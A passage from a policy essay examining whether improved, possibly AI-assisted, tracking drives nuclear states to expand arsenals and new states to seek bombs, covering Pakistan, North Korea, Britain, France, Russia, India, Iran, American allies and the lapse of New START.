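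India's behaviour has other possible explanations. Its weapons scientists may be building accurate missiles simply because they can, or its officials may be bluffing to make Pakistan waste money. Clary and Narang consider both unlikely, partly because India's defence budget is tight and politicians scrutinise it closely. India's motive hardly matters to Pakistan, whose generals have to plan for what India might be able to do.

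### What Pakistani officials say they fear

Pakistani officials talk much more about missile defences and an Indian invasion than about satellites. Pakistan first tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, in January 2017. The armed forces said the missile would ensure the "survivability" of Pakistan's missiles as missile defences spread in the region, meaning their ability to get past interceptors, not to survive an attack on the ground. Clary and Narang point out that the Ababeel, like other multiple-warhead missiles, would be a more tempting target before launch.

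Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to run the organisation in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has explained the country's nuclear policy more fully than anyone else. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 speech in which he said Pakistan could strike any kind of target in India despite Indian interceptors and the Russian S-400 system that India was buying. He had earlier described the short-range Nasr missile as a response to people in India who were "toying with the idea" of a conventional war.

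Some of Pakistan's missiles also have little to do with protecting its own arsenal. The Nasr has a range of only about 70 kilometres, so it is useful against an invading army but not against Indian cities far from the border. The Shaheen-III shows that Pakistan has some interest in counterforce too. It has a range of 2,750 kilometres because, according to Kidwai, Pakistan wanted to reach islands in the eastern Indian Ocean where India might base nuclear weapons.

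None of these statements mentions AI. They fit Bracken's impression that Pakistan was slow to see how better tracking threatened it, although its generals may be more worried in private.

### Why the estimate stayed at 170

In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023*, Kristensen, Korda and Johns estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads. They wrote in their summary that it could have around 200 by 2025, but in the article itself they gave the date as the late 2020s. The 2025 edition repeated the estimate of 170 and the projection of about 200 by the late 2020s. Kristensen and Korda still estimated 170 in January 2026. Clary and Narang had cited projections of as many as 250 by 2025.

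Pakistan's actual stockpile may have grown a little. The 2023 estimate assigned one warhead to each of 36 aircraft and 126 missile launchers and added eight for missiles not yet in service. This method would probably miss extra warheads that Pakistan made and put in storage. Each of the 24 Nasr launchers has up to four tubes but counts as one warhead, because most of its missiles are probably conventional. If every tube held a nuclear missile, the total would rise by up to 72. Kristensen and colleagues think Pakistan adds five to ten warheads in an average year, which would have meant 10 to 20 more between 2023 and 2025. Either production has paused or the estimate is too rough to show slow growth, but there is no sign of a rapid buildup.

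Pakistan has enough fissile material to build warheads faster if it wanted to, so a shortage doesn't explain its pace. At the start of 2024 it had roughly 5,300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 580 kilograms of plutonium for weapons. Allowing for uncertainty about these amounts, Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Pakistan could in theory make between 308 and 569 simple warheads, roughly two to three times as many as it has. It produces enough material each year for another 14 to 27, though it probably keeps some in reserve.

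Pakistan does not have enough launchers for several hundred warheads, and its new missiles are late. The Ababeel flew successfully in 2017 and 2023, reportedly failed in August 2025, and is probably not in service. The Shaheen-III needs more tests, and Pakistan is still developing its nuclear missiles for submarines. But it has spent the past decade expanding the factory complex where it assembles truck launchers. If several new missiles enter service together, the stockpile could grow quickly around 2030, and the present plateau would be a pause between two generations of weapons.

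Cost may have added to the delay, since Pakistan came close to defaulting on its foreign debts in 2023. But it had already built four plutonium reactors and its main enrichment plants, so a few more warheads would have been fairly cheap. Cost would have been a bigger obstacle to buying new missiles and the eight submarines it has ordered from China.

Pakistan may also have decided that it is better to protect its weapons than to add to them. Satellite images show what appear to be new tunnels, stronger bunkers and extra fences at Sargodha, a large complex that may store nuclear bombs. Kristensen and colleagues expect the stockpile to level off unless India greatly expands its nuclear or conventional forces.

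In May 2025, after an attack by militants in Kashmir, India fired conventional missiles at several Pakistani bases, including some that analysts associate with nuclear weapons. Pakistan later advertised contracts to repair facilities at Sargodha and elsewhere. The strikes were better evidence of danger than any article by a retired Indian general. Pakistan may yet respond with more warheads, since the latest estimate came only eight months after the fighting, which was too soon for it to have built new missiles and launchers.

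Since 2018, India has added about 50 to 60 warheads and Pakistan about 20 to 30. Pakistan is the more vulnerable of the two, yet it built fewer, even though it had enough fissile material to keep up. This is evidence against the idea that a state will build more warheads whenever a rival gets better at finding them. It fits better with the weaker claim that such a state will do something to protect its forces, and may choose tunnels, dispersal or new missiles instead.

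### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a vulnerable state building more warheads. Its estimated stockpile rose from 50 to 60 warheads during 2025, the largest percentage increase of any nuclear state. Kristensen and Korda report that the country was probably still enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel that year, and they expect the arsenal to keep growing. In a speech published on New Year's Day 2023, Kim Jong Un called for an "exponential" increase, citing the hostility of the United States and South Korea.

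Kim has good reason to fear a disarming strike. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to destroy the North's missiles if they appear ready for launch (the "Kill Chain"), intercept any that get through, and kill the North's leaders in retaliation for an attack. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law looks like a response to such threats. It orders automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system, and it also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or nuclear command is imminent.

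North Korea is also making its missiles harder to destroy before launch. Crews usually have to fuel a liquid-fuel missile before they can fire it, which gives an enemy more time to find it. Pakistan's Ghauri, which is based on a North Korean design, has this weakness. A solid-fuel missile is always fuelled, so its crew can drive out of a tunnel, fire and leave. North Korea first tested a truck-mounted solid-fuel intercontinental missile in 2023 and unveiled another, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. It is also developing shorter-range missiles that manoeuvre to avoid interceptors.

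More warheads would help North Korea, but not dramatically. If a tenth of the arsenal survives an attack, 80 percent of the surviving warheads work and there are no defences, an arsenal of 60 would deliver about five warheads on average, and an arsenal of 90 about seven. North Korea would gain more by doubling the share that survives, which is presumably one reason it is also investing in solid fuel and tunnels.

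It is harder to tell how much of the growth comes from vulnerability. North Korea has been adding warheads since its first nuclear test in 2006, long before AI could have done much to help anyone find them. A state that starts with a handful of weapons is likely to want more whatever its enemies do. Kim also wants weapons for more than retaliation. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea is developing both small and large warheads to have more ways to use them, and small ones are best suited to fighting or threatening South Korea.

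On the four tests applied to the Cold War, the evidence from North Korea is strong for weapons and reasonably strong for documents, though a published law is partly propaganda. The evidence on timing is weak, because the arsenal's growth doesn't follow any particular advance in American or South Korean tracking. AI did not start the build-up, though it could make Kim's fears worse.

### Britain

In 2021 Britain raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. It had intended to cut the stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s. The government's defence and foreign policy review that year attributed the increase to a more dangerous world, including new technological and doctrinal threats. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, told the BBC that Russia had invested heavily in missile defence and that Britain's deterrent had to remain credible.

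These explanations are mainly about getting warheads to their targets. Extra warheads would go on the same four submarines, so an enemy would not have more submarines to find. The higher limit makes more sense as a response to interceptors, which had also led Britain to develop Chevaline half a century earlier. Britain gave up warheads then to make room for decoys.

The higher limit may also have a logistical purpose, because Britain is developing a new warhead and will probably have to store old and new ones at the same time during the changeover. Kristensen and Korda don't think Britain had increased its stockpile by January 2026, though they expect it to. Any increase will be difficult to confirm because the government stopped publishing figures when it raised the limit.

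Alliance politics had more to do with Britain's 2025 decision to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft so that the Royal Air Force could join NATO's nuclear mission, under which allied aircraft would carry American bombs. These bombs would not count towards Britain's own stockpile. The decision came amid doubts about the United States' reliability as an ally under President Trump's second administration, but those doubts cannot explain why Britain had raised its warhead limit four years earlier.

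### France

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), the French president gave four reasons for ordering more warheads: rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility that enemies might act together, and the spread of nuclear weapons. The increase was France's first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). Macron did not say how many warheads he had ordered, and said France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

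The first reason concerns the share of French warheads that would reach their targets, while the others concern how many targets there might be. Macron pointed to North Korea's support for Russia's war in Ukraine and to Russia's dependence on China, and said that no "combination of adversaries" should be able to attack France without suffering irrecoverable damage. A state that wants to land ten warheads on each of two enemies, instead of on just one enemy, needs twice as many warheads even if its weapons are no more vulnerable than before.

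*La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure the French Ministry of the Armed Forces published after the speech, attributes the decision to build more warheads to more complicated threats and expected improvements in missile defence. But it also says French missiles will always be able to get through missile defences, because they combine speed, stealth, manoeuvres, jamming and decoys. If the ministry is that confident, missile defence can't be the whole reason for building more warheads, and the prospect of facing several enemies may matter more.

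Macron announced the increase first, then offered European allies a new arrangement called forward deterrence, in which they could take part in French nuclear exercises and sometimes host French nuclear-capable aircraft. He did not say that France needed more warheads to protect them. This weakens the explanation that France was enlarging its arsenal mainly to supplement American protection of Europe, although a president addressing a French audience had good reason to present the decision as a national one.

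Forward deterrence is also partly meant to help France's nuclear-armed aircraft survive an attack. France bases them mainly at three airfields, which an enemy could strike with conventional missiles. Macron compared spreading the aircraft across Europe to the way submarines disappear into the ocean, and said it would complicate an enemy's calculations. IFRI, a French research institute, also interprets the plan as a way to improve the aircraft's chances of survival. Besides any benefit to Poland or Germany, the alliance would therefore give an enemy more sites to target without requiring France to build more warheads.

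New aircraft may account for some of the extra warheads too. A year before the speech, France announced that it would reopen a nuclear air base in the east, and it plans to station two more squadrons there by 2035. Kristensen and Korda expect these plans to increase the stockpile. However, France has dismantled its plants for making weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so it has to reuse material it already owns, which limits how many warheads it can add.

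### Russia

Russia has worried about American missile defences for decades, but it has responded mainly by developing new kinds of weapons rather than adding warheads. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several of them and blamed America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included the Avangard, which glides and manoeuvres towards its target, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

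These weapons would reduce the share of warheads that defences stop, so more would arrive without Russia needing a larger arsenal. Russia's arsenal was already large enough that even a small surviving fraction could destroy many cities. Until February 2026, the New START treaty also limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, which made improving missiles more attractive than adding them.

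The Burevestnik is useful mainly for retaliation. Russia claimed that the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in an October 2025 test, an average of some 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. At that speed, it would be a poor choice for a surprise attack on American missiles. Several earlier tests failed disastrously, and Kristensen and Korda think it is probably years from entering service. Pride may help explain why Russia continues with such a difficult project when decoys and ordinary missiles could serve much of the same purpose.

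Russia's estimated stockpile rose by about 90 warheads during 2025, mostly because analysts revised their figures. The American admiral in charge of nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than Kristensen and Korda's estimate. That same month, the State Department reported no sign of a large increase in Russia's shorter-range weapons.

### India's own forces

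India is stronger than Pakistan but weaker than China. It had an estimated 30 to 40 warheads in 2003, 130 to 140 in 2018 and about 190 in January 2026. Its newest long-range missiles are mostly meant to reach China, and it has been moving some of its weapons to sea.

India commissioned its first ballistic missile submarine, the Arihant, in 2016. Its original missile could fly only about 750 kilometres, so from Indian waters it could hit Pakistan but not China. The newer K-4 has a range of about 3,500 kilometres and can reach eastern China from the Indian Ocean. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026) includes a picture of a third submarine, the Aridhaman. Kristensen and Korda now count 12 Indian warheads as deployed because they assume that one submarine sometimes patrols with them.

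India is also sealing some of its land-based missiles in canisters, probably with their warheads attached. Former officers told Narang that crews could have some of the weapons meant for Pakistan ready within minutes. Such readiness would help India fire before an attack landed, but it would also help India strike first with little warning.

In March 2024 India tested the Agni-V with more than one warhead. V.K. Saraswat, who led India's military research agency, had said years earlier that multiple warheads would let one missile do the work of four. Multiple warheads are a cheap way to increase the damage from the missiles that survive a Chinese attack. But replacing four missiles with one would give China one target instead of four, so it would be a strange choice for a government mainly afraid of losing its missiles on the ground.

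Fear of a disarming strike explains India's submarines better than it explains its multiple warheads. Neither proves that India was thinking only of retaliation, because any missile that can reach China can also hit Pakistan if fired on a steeper or flatter path. That ambiguity helps spread the pressure from China to India and from India to Pakistan.

### Does any government blame AI?

No government cites AI as a reason for building warheads in the official explanations described here. France's brochure is the most detailed, and it doesn't mention AI. Kristensen and Korda, who follow all nine arsenals, discuss AI mainly as a tool for maintaining, monitoring and training nuclear forces. They think governments modernise for several reasons, including ageing weapons, lobbying by companies and a lack of treaties. They suggest the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second-strike capability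 as rivals improve their offensive and defensive weapons. AI could contribute to those improvements, but they don't single it out.

Governments' silence about AI is weak evidence that they are unconcerned. A leader can complain about a rival's missile defences without admitting much, because everyone can see the interceptors, but admitting that an enemy's software might find the country's submarines or missile trucks would make its deterrent look less dependable. Britain's reference to technological threats is vague enough to include AI. Governments also planned many of the weapons now entering service before recent AI existed, so any effect on their plans would take time to appear.

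The table compares the six cases. The last column refers to AI as a reason for changing the arsenal.

| State | Threat officials describe | Main response | Change in warheads | Do official sources name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Indian invasion and missile defence | Battlefield missiles, multiple warheads, better protection | About 170 in both 2023 and 2026 | Not in Kidwai's quoted remarks or the Ababeel announcement |
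| North Korea | Attack on its leaders and weapons | More warheads, solid-fuel missiles, automatic retaliation | From 50 to 60 during 2025 | Not in the 2022 nuclear law |
| Britain | New technology and doctrines, especially Russian missile defence | Higher limit on warheads | Limit raised from 225 to 260, but stockpile still about 225 | Not in the 2021 explanation of the limit |
| France | Better defences and several enemies at once | More warheads, and aircraft spread across Europe | About 290 before the increase, new total secret | Not in Macron's speech or the ministry's brochure |
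| Russia | American missile defence | Gliders, nuclear-powered missiles and torpedoes | From 4,309 to 4,400 during 2025, mostly revised estimates | Not in Putin's 2018 explanation of the new weapons |
| India | China and Pakistan | Submarines, multiple warheads, missiles ready to fire | From 180 to 190 during 2025 | Not in the doctrine it published in 2003 |

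## Does the same pressure push new states to build nuclear weapons?

All six of those governments already had nuclear weapons to protect. A government without nuclear weapons has a harder choice. If its enemy can use AI to pick targets and follow vehicles faster, the government has more reason to want a nuclear deterrent. But the enemy could also use the same satellites, intercepted messages and software to find the weapons programme and bomb it before the government has a weapon.

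### The vulnerable stage

Suppose country C has no nuclear weapons and starts building them next to a hostile neighbour. If the neighbour finds out, it has a strong reason to attack, and C has nothing to retaliate with. The first bomb may not help much, because one well-aimed strike could destroy it. C has to keep building until it has enough weapons that its neighbour can't count on destroying them all. This number is the entry threshold. A state with 60 warheads is already past it, and those warheads help protect the state while it builds more.

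Better surveillance raises the threshold and gives the neighbour more time to attack. In the table, C makes three bombs a year and wants a 95 percent chance that at least one would survive. Until C reaches that point, there is a 20 percent chance each year that the neighbour attacks.

| Chance that each bomb survives | Bombs needed | Years to build them | Chance of finishing without being attacked |
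|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 20% | 14 | 4.7 | 35% |
| 10% | 29 | 9.7 | 12% |

These odds are too pessimistic if the neighbour is deterred from attacking once C might have a bomb or two, as Waltz would expect. Conventional weapons can also protect a state during the vulnerable stage. North Korea was hard to attack because its conventional weapons could reach Seoul, as George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *‘핵 저지’ 하겠다며 시작된 전쟁, ‘핵무장’ 필요성만 키웠나*, a July 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Few other states can threaten a rival's capital so easily.

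### A model of hiding and finding

AI could also help C keep its programme secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help a secret programme and those that help outsiders detect it. Language models could replace some of the scarce experts who know how to make a bomb. Simulations could replace tests that outsiders might notice, and 3D printers might make centrifuge parts that a state would otherwise have to import. Outsiders, meanwhile, can use satellites to detect the heat from reactors and enrichment plants, and software to spot suspicious purchases in trade records.

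Allison and Herzog expect AI and 3D printers to improve more steadily than methods for detecting secret nuclear programmes. Companies keep improving these technologies because customers pay for them, whereas governments usually improve detection in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

The model gives each side a score. The score for helping a programme, P, starts at 20 and the score for detection, D, starts at 50, because detectors are ahead today. P follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

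P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g sets the speed of growth. D rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. The gap between the scores determines how likely outsiders are to detect a programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The chance of finding a secret nuclear programme changes sharply depending on whether detectors are ahead or behind. Detectors have about a 98 percent chance of finding a programme if they are ten points ahead, but only about a 12 percent chance if they are ten points behind. The chance never falls below 10 percent, because bad luck could expose any secret programme.

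Allison and Herzog then assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 5 percent per year in total. In the fastest scenario, P overtakes D after about a year. Over the remaining nine years, a 5 percent annual chance of an attempt and a 90 percent chance that it escapes detection give about 0.4 expected undetected attempts, or a 33 percent chance of at least one.

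They also simulate a crash programme that raises D to 82 within six years. In another variation, states notice when hiding has become easy, and attempts become up to four times as frequent. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| How fast P initially doubles | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Crash programme, more attempts |
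|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the danger if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, they think governments would do better to restrict the technology or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

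The assumptions largely determine this result. P can reach 120 while D never exceeds 82, so the hiders always win eventually, and only the date varies. Even the reassuring figure of under 1 percent depends on stopping after ten years, because by the same equation P would pass 82 about four months later. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings for P between 100 and 140, all above D's maximum. The ceiling is meant to represent physical limits, such as how much uranium a state can enrich. If those limits held P below 50, detectors would stay ahead indefinitely.

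The growth rates also come from 3D printing, computer chips and AI models rather than from measurements of how well states hide enrichment plants. In the slowest scenario, language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level they have already passed. But even with excellent advice from AI, a state still needs tonnes of uranium and somewhere to enrich it.

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. It is useful for showing which inputs matter, and the most important is how many more states would try to build nuclear weapons if hiding the effort became easy. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation implies a cut of only about 6 percent.

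The model has two large gaps on the question of whether AI creates new nuclear states. It leaves out fear of attack, so an enemy's better weapons never make a state want a bomb more. It also assumes that detection ends a programme, but North Korea built a bomb even though the world knew about its programme. What happens after detection depends on whether anyone is willing and able to stop the programme.

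### Iran

Iran was the leading example of what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls hedging, developing the skills and materials for a bomb without deciding to build one. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missiles, generals and scientists, and the United States later joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days.

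AI had a supporting role in Israel's attack on Iran. In Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer says AI helped his colleagues sift quickly through large amounts of data. But Israel also relied on spies, drones that agents had smuggled into Iran, and at least three years of preparation. Israeli officials told ProPublica that commando raids were pivotal. No one needed AI to find the main enrichment plants, because IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day.

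According to ProPublica, the campaign destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's missile launchers. If Iran had owned two nuclear missiles, each with a 20 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would have been 36 percent. With ten missiles, it would have been 89 percent. Iran could also have fired some before losing them, since the campaign lasted for days, but Israel would have hunted nuclear missiles harder than ordinary ones. Either way, an arsenal of only a few bombs would have been the least dependable.

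The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, American military software that uses AI to combine intelligence and plan strikes. A week into the war, AFP's *Questions over AI capability as tech guides Iran strikes* (2026) reported that experts believed AI had helped choose targets, but that nobody had confirmed exactly how.

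By July the American commander reportedly said that his forces had mostly run out of targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence would be an even bigger problem for an attacker trying to find a few hidden bombs that the defender keeps moving.

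### What is left of the Iranian programme

The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to build a bomb. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired Israeli general who used to head research for military intelligence, told JNS in July that very little had happened in the programme since. He said Iran would need a very long time to make a weapon because the strikes had wrecked its weapons laboratories and its uranium conversion plant. Kuperwasser has reason to present the strikes as a success, but American and European officials had also seen little rebuilding in the six months after the first campaign, according to Ynet's *Trump changes course on Iran as Israeli intelligence warns*.

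The attacks also made the programme much harder to monitor. Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location of the 60 percent enriched uranium or of another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

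Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored the 60 percent uranium, but Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, notes that inspectors cannot tell from the images what is in the plant. The US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the US cannot learn everything it wants to know from sensors and software. The detection score in Allison and Herzog's model only rises, but outsiders lost much of their view of Iran's nuclear work within days because they no longer had inspectors there.

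An attacker that finds a site may still be unable to destroy it. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near the bombed plant at Natanz. The mountain's location is known, but the site is so deep that the Pentagon has been testing weapons that might penetrate further than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

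### Does Iran now want a bomb more?

Many influential Iranians say their country should build nuclear weapons. Sharifi writes in *With War In Limbo* that officials are openly calling for one, and that the taboo Khamenei's religious ruling had supported has weakened. The change began before the second war. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister.

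Iran's government has not announced a change in its nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear deterrence* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, quotes the secretary of the national security council, Mohsen Rezaei, as saying that leaders are debating whether to keep their pre-war doctrine but have made "no new decision". Iran may want its enemies to hear this debate, since the threat of a bomb is one of its few remaining bargaining tools. In June it signed a memorandum with the United States that ruled out nuclear weapons, but the two sides left the uranium and inspections for later talks, which had made no progress by November.

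Iranian officials mostly talk about the attacks themselves rather than the technology used in them. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations complained to the Security Council in November about "the weaponization of AI", but the remarks O'Connor quotes are about escalation and civilian deaths, not the need for a deterrent. Two wars in nine months, both started while Iran was negotiating with Washington, would have strengthened the case for a bomb even if neither attacker had used AI.

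Ray Takeyh argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that repeated strikes can delay Iran's nuclear programme but may leave the country more determined to hide it. Iran does seem more likely to hide its work than to build a bomb openly, which would probably bring another attack before it had one to retaliate with. But Israeli agents knew where Iran's generals lived and worked, so Tehran would have reason to doubt that it could keep a hidden programme secret.

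### The lessons other governments draw

Alluding to Iran in March 2026, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un said that keeping his nuclear arsenal had been the right decision, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports. People who share this view often cite Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and whose regime fell in 2011. Perkovich considers this argument too simple, because Libya was not able to make a bomb even before it gave up the programme.

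Saeid Golkar of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs draws almost the opposite lesson, also in Kyunghyang Shinmun. He thinks Iran learned from the war that it could survive and deter enemies without nuclear weapons, by using missiles, drones, allied militias and attacks on shipping. These methods did make the war more damaging, but Iran had failed to deter either attack.

Iran's neighbours are more worried about an Iranian bomb than about AI. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said in February 2026 that if Iran got nuclear weapons, Turkey might have to join the race. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said much the same in 2023. Both statements are conditional, so a wave of new nuclear states in the Middle East would probably have to start with Iran.

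### American allies

The United States promises to defend many of its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended deterrence. These allies have little reason to fear American AI themselves, but it could indirectly lead them to doubt that promise. If China builds more warheads because it fears a disarming strike, more of them would survive one. If a tenth of China's intercontinental missiles survived, each with one warhead, about ten warheads would have been left in 2020, compared with about 40 today. An American president might then be less willing to risk Los Angeles to defend Seoul, and South Korea might want its own bomb. A larger Russian force could worry Poland in the same way.

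Public support for a bomb is strongest in South Korea, but it hasn't risen with China's arsenal. The East Asia Institute, a research group in Seoul, asks whether people would support nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat persists. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat*, 69.6 percent said yes in 2022 and 69.1 percent in July 2026, although China's stockpile grew by about half in between. American reassurance seems to reduce support, at least for a while. Support dropped to 58.5 percent in 2023, after Washington promised closer cooperation on nuclear deterrence, and rebounded to 71.4 percent a year later.

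Other polls give different totals because their questions differ. The Asan Institute found a record 80 percent in favour in April 2026. Gallup Korea found 65 percent in favour in August, and 58 percent among those who didn't think North Korea might start a war, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Many South Koreans therefore want a bomb for reasons beyond an immediate threat.

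The South Korean government, however, has repeatedly said it has no plans to build nuclear weapons, because of the sanctions that could follow, and President Lee Jae Myung still wants a Korean peninsula without them, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). South Korea does plan at least three nuclear-powered submarines, whose low-enriched fuel would be unsuitable for bombs. In a poll of Americans reported in The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 58 percent supported the submarines but 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb.

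Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that the country should strengthen its security, even on the basis of "nuclear potential". That could mean a Polish bomb or hosting allied weapons, and France's offer of forward deterrence gives Poland a much quicker option than building its own. Japan could probably build a bomb sooner than Poland, since it has separated plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry. But in 1967 its government adopted a policy of not possessing, making or hosting nuclear weapons, and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would make it very hard to win public support for a reversal.

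Perkovich writes that South Korea, Japan and Poland worry that the United States would not fight for them. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) cites the reported transfer of American missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East as a reason for concern in East Asia. A larger Chinese arsenal could deepen these doubts, but America's own behaviour is the more obvious cause so far.

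### A weaker treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and must accept inspections. In May 2026 a four-week conference to review the treaty ended without agreement, as the previous two had. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Negotiators had also cut a direct call for American and Russian talks on replacing New START and any mention of North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

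Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the same divisions in November. The treaty remains in force, though, and no new nuclear state appeared after the failed conferences of 2015 and 2022. The bombing of inspected sites may do more damage. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and both times the attacks followed IAEA findings. If other governments see declared sites as future targets, they will declare less, and even very good software may not replace what inspectors learn in person.

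### Which states are likeliest to try?

If a state would have to start from nothing and has an enemy willing to bomb it, the risk of being caught building nuclear weapons probably outweighs the added fear that pushes it to build them. Such a state needs years to produce its first uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and AI-assisted surveillance gives the enemy a better chance of noticing. It would be safer with more missiles, drones and tunnels, or with a nuclear-armed ally.

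Iran is different because it already has the uranium, has already suffered the attacks that a weapons programme was likely to provoke, and no longer admits inspectors to its most important nuclear sites. Its reasons to build a bomb have probably grown more than its fear of being caught, although damaged laboratories and Israeli spies could still stop it.

Secrecy matters least to South Korea and Japan. Either could openly leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and the United States would be far more likely to impose sanctions than to bomb them. The consequences of defying the United States deter them now, but will deter them less if they stop believing that it would defend them.

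North Korea can add ten warheads in a year without going through the vulnerable stage again, so fear of AI is more likely to enlarge arsenals like North Korea's than to create a tenth nuclear state.

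## How do rivals respond to a larger arsenal, and what could limit the race?

When China or North Korea adds warheads, other governments can count the new missiles but can't be sure what they are for. If country B expects a tenth of its missiles to survive an attack by country A, and 80 percent of those to work, it needs 125 missiles to land ten in retaliation. If B fired first, about 100 would arrive, making the same force ten times as destructive.

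This is a security dilemma because B's protection against attack puts A in more danger, and the dilemma worsens as B feels more vulnerable. If B expected half its missiles to survive an attack, it would need only 25 and could land 20 by firing first. If it expected 2 percent to survive, it would need 625 and could land 500 by firing first.

### China, the United States and Russia

Among China's purchases, its more than 300 new missile silos worry American planners most. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* explains that US policy is to deter an attack and, if deterrence fails, to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as practicable. The silos help China because attacking them would use up American warheads. For the same reason, some American experts want more deployed warheads, enough to threaten the silos and Russia's forces at the same time.

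In October 2023 a bipartisan commission created by Congress urged the government to prepare to put reserve warheads on its missiles. The New START treaty still prevented the government from deploying them, because it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two countries also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but the State Department found no large-scale breach of the limits afterwards.

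In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a better treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement was "impossible" without China, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

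Both countries could deploy spare warheads without building new missiles. The table uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

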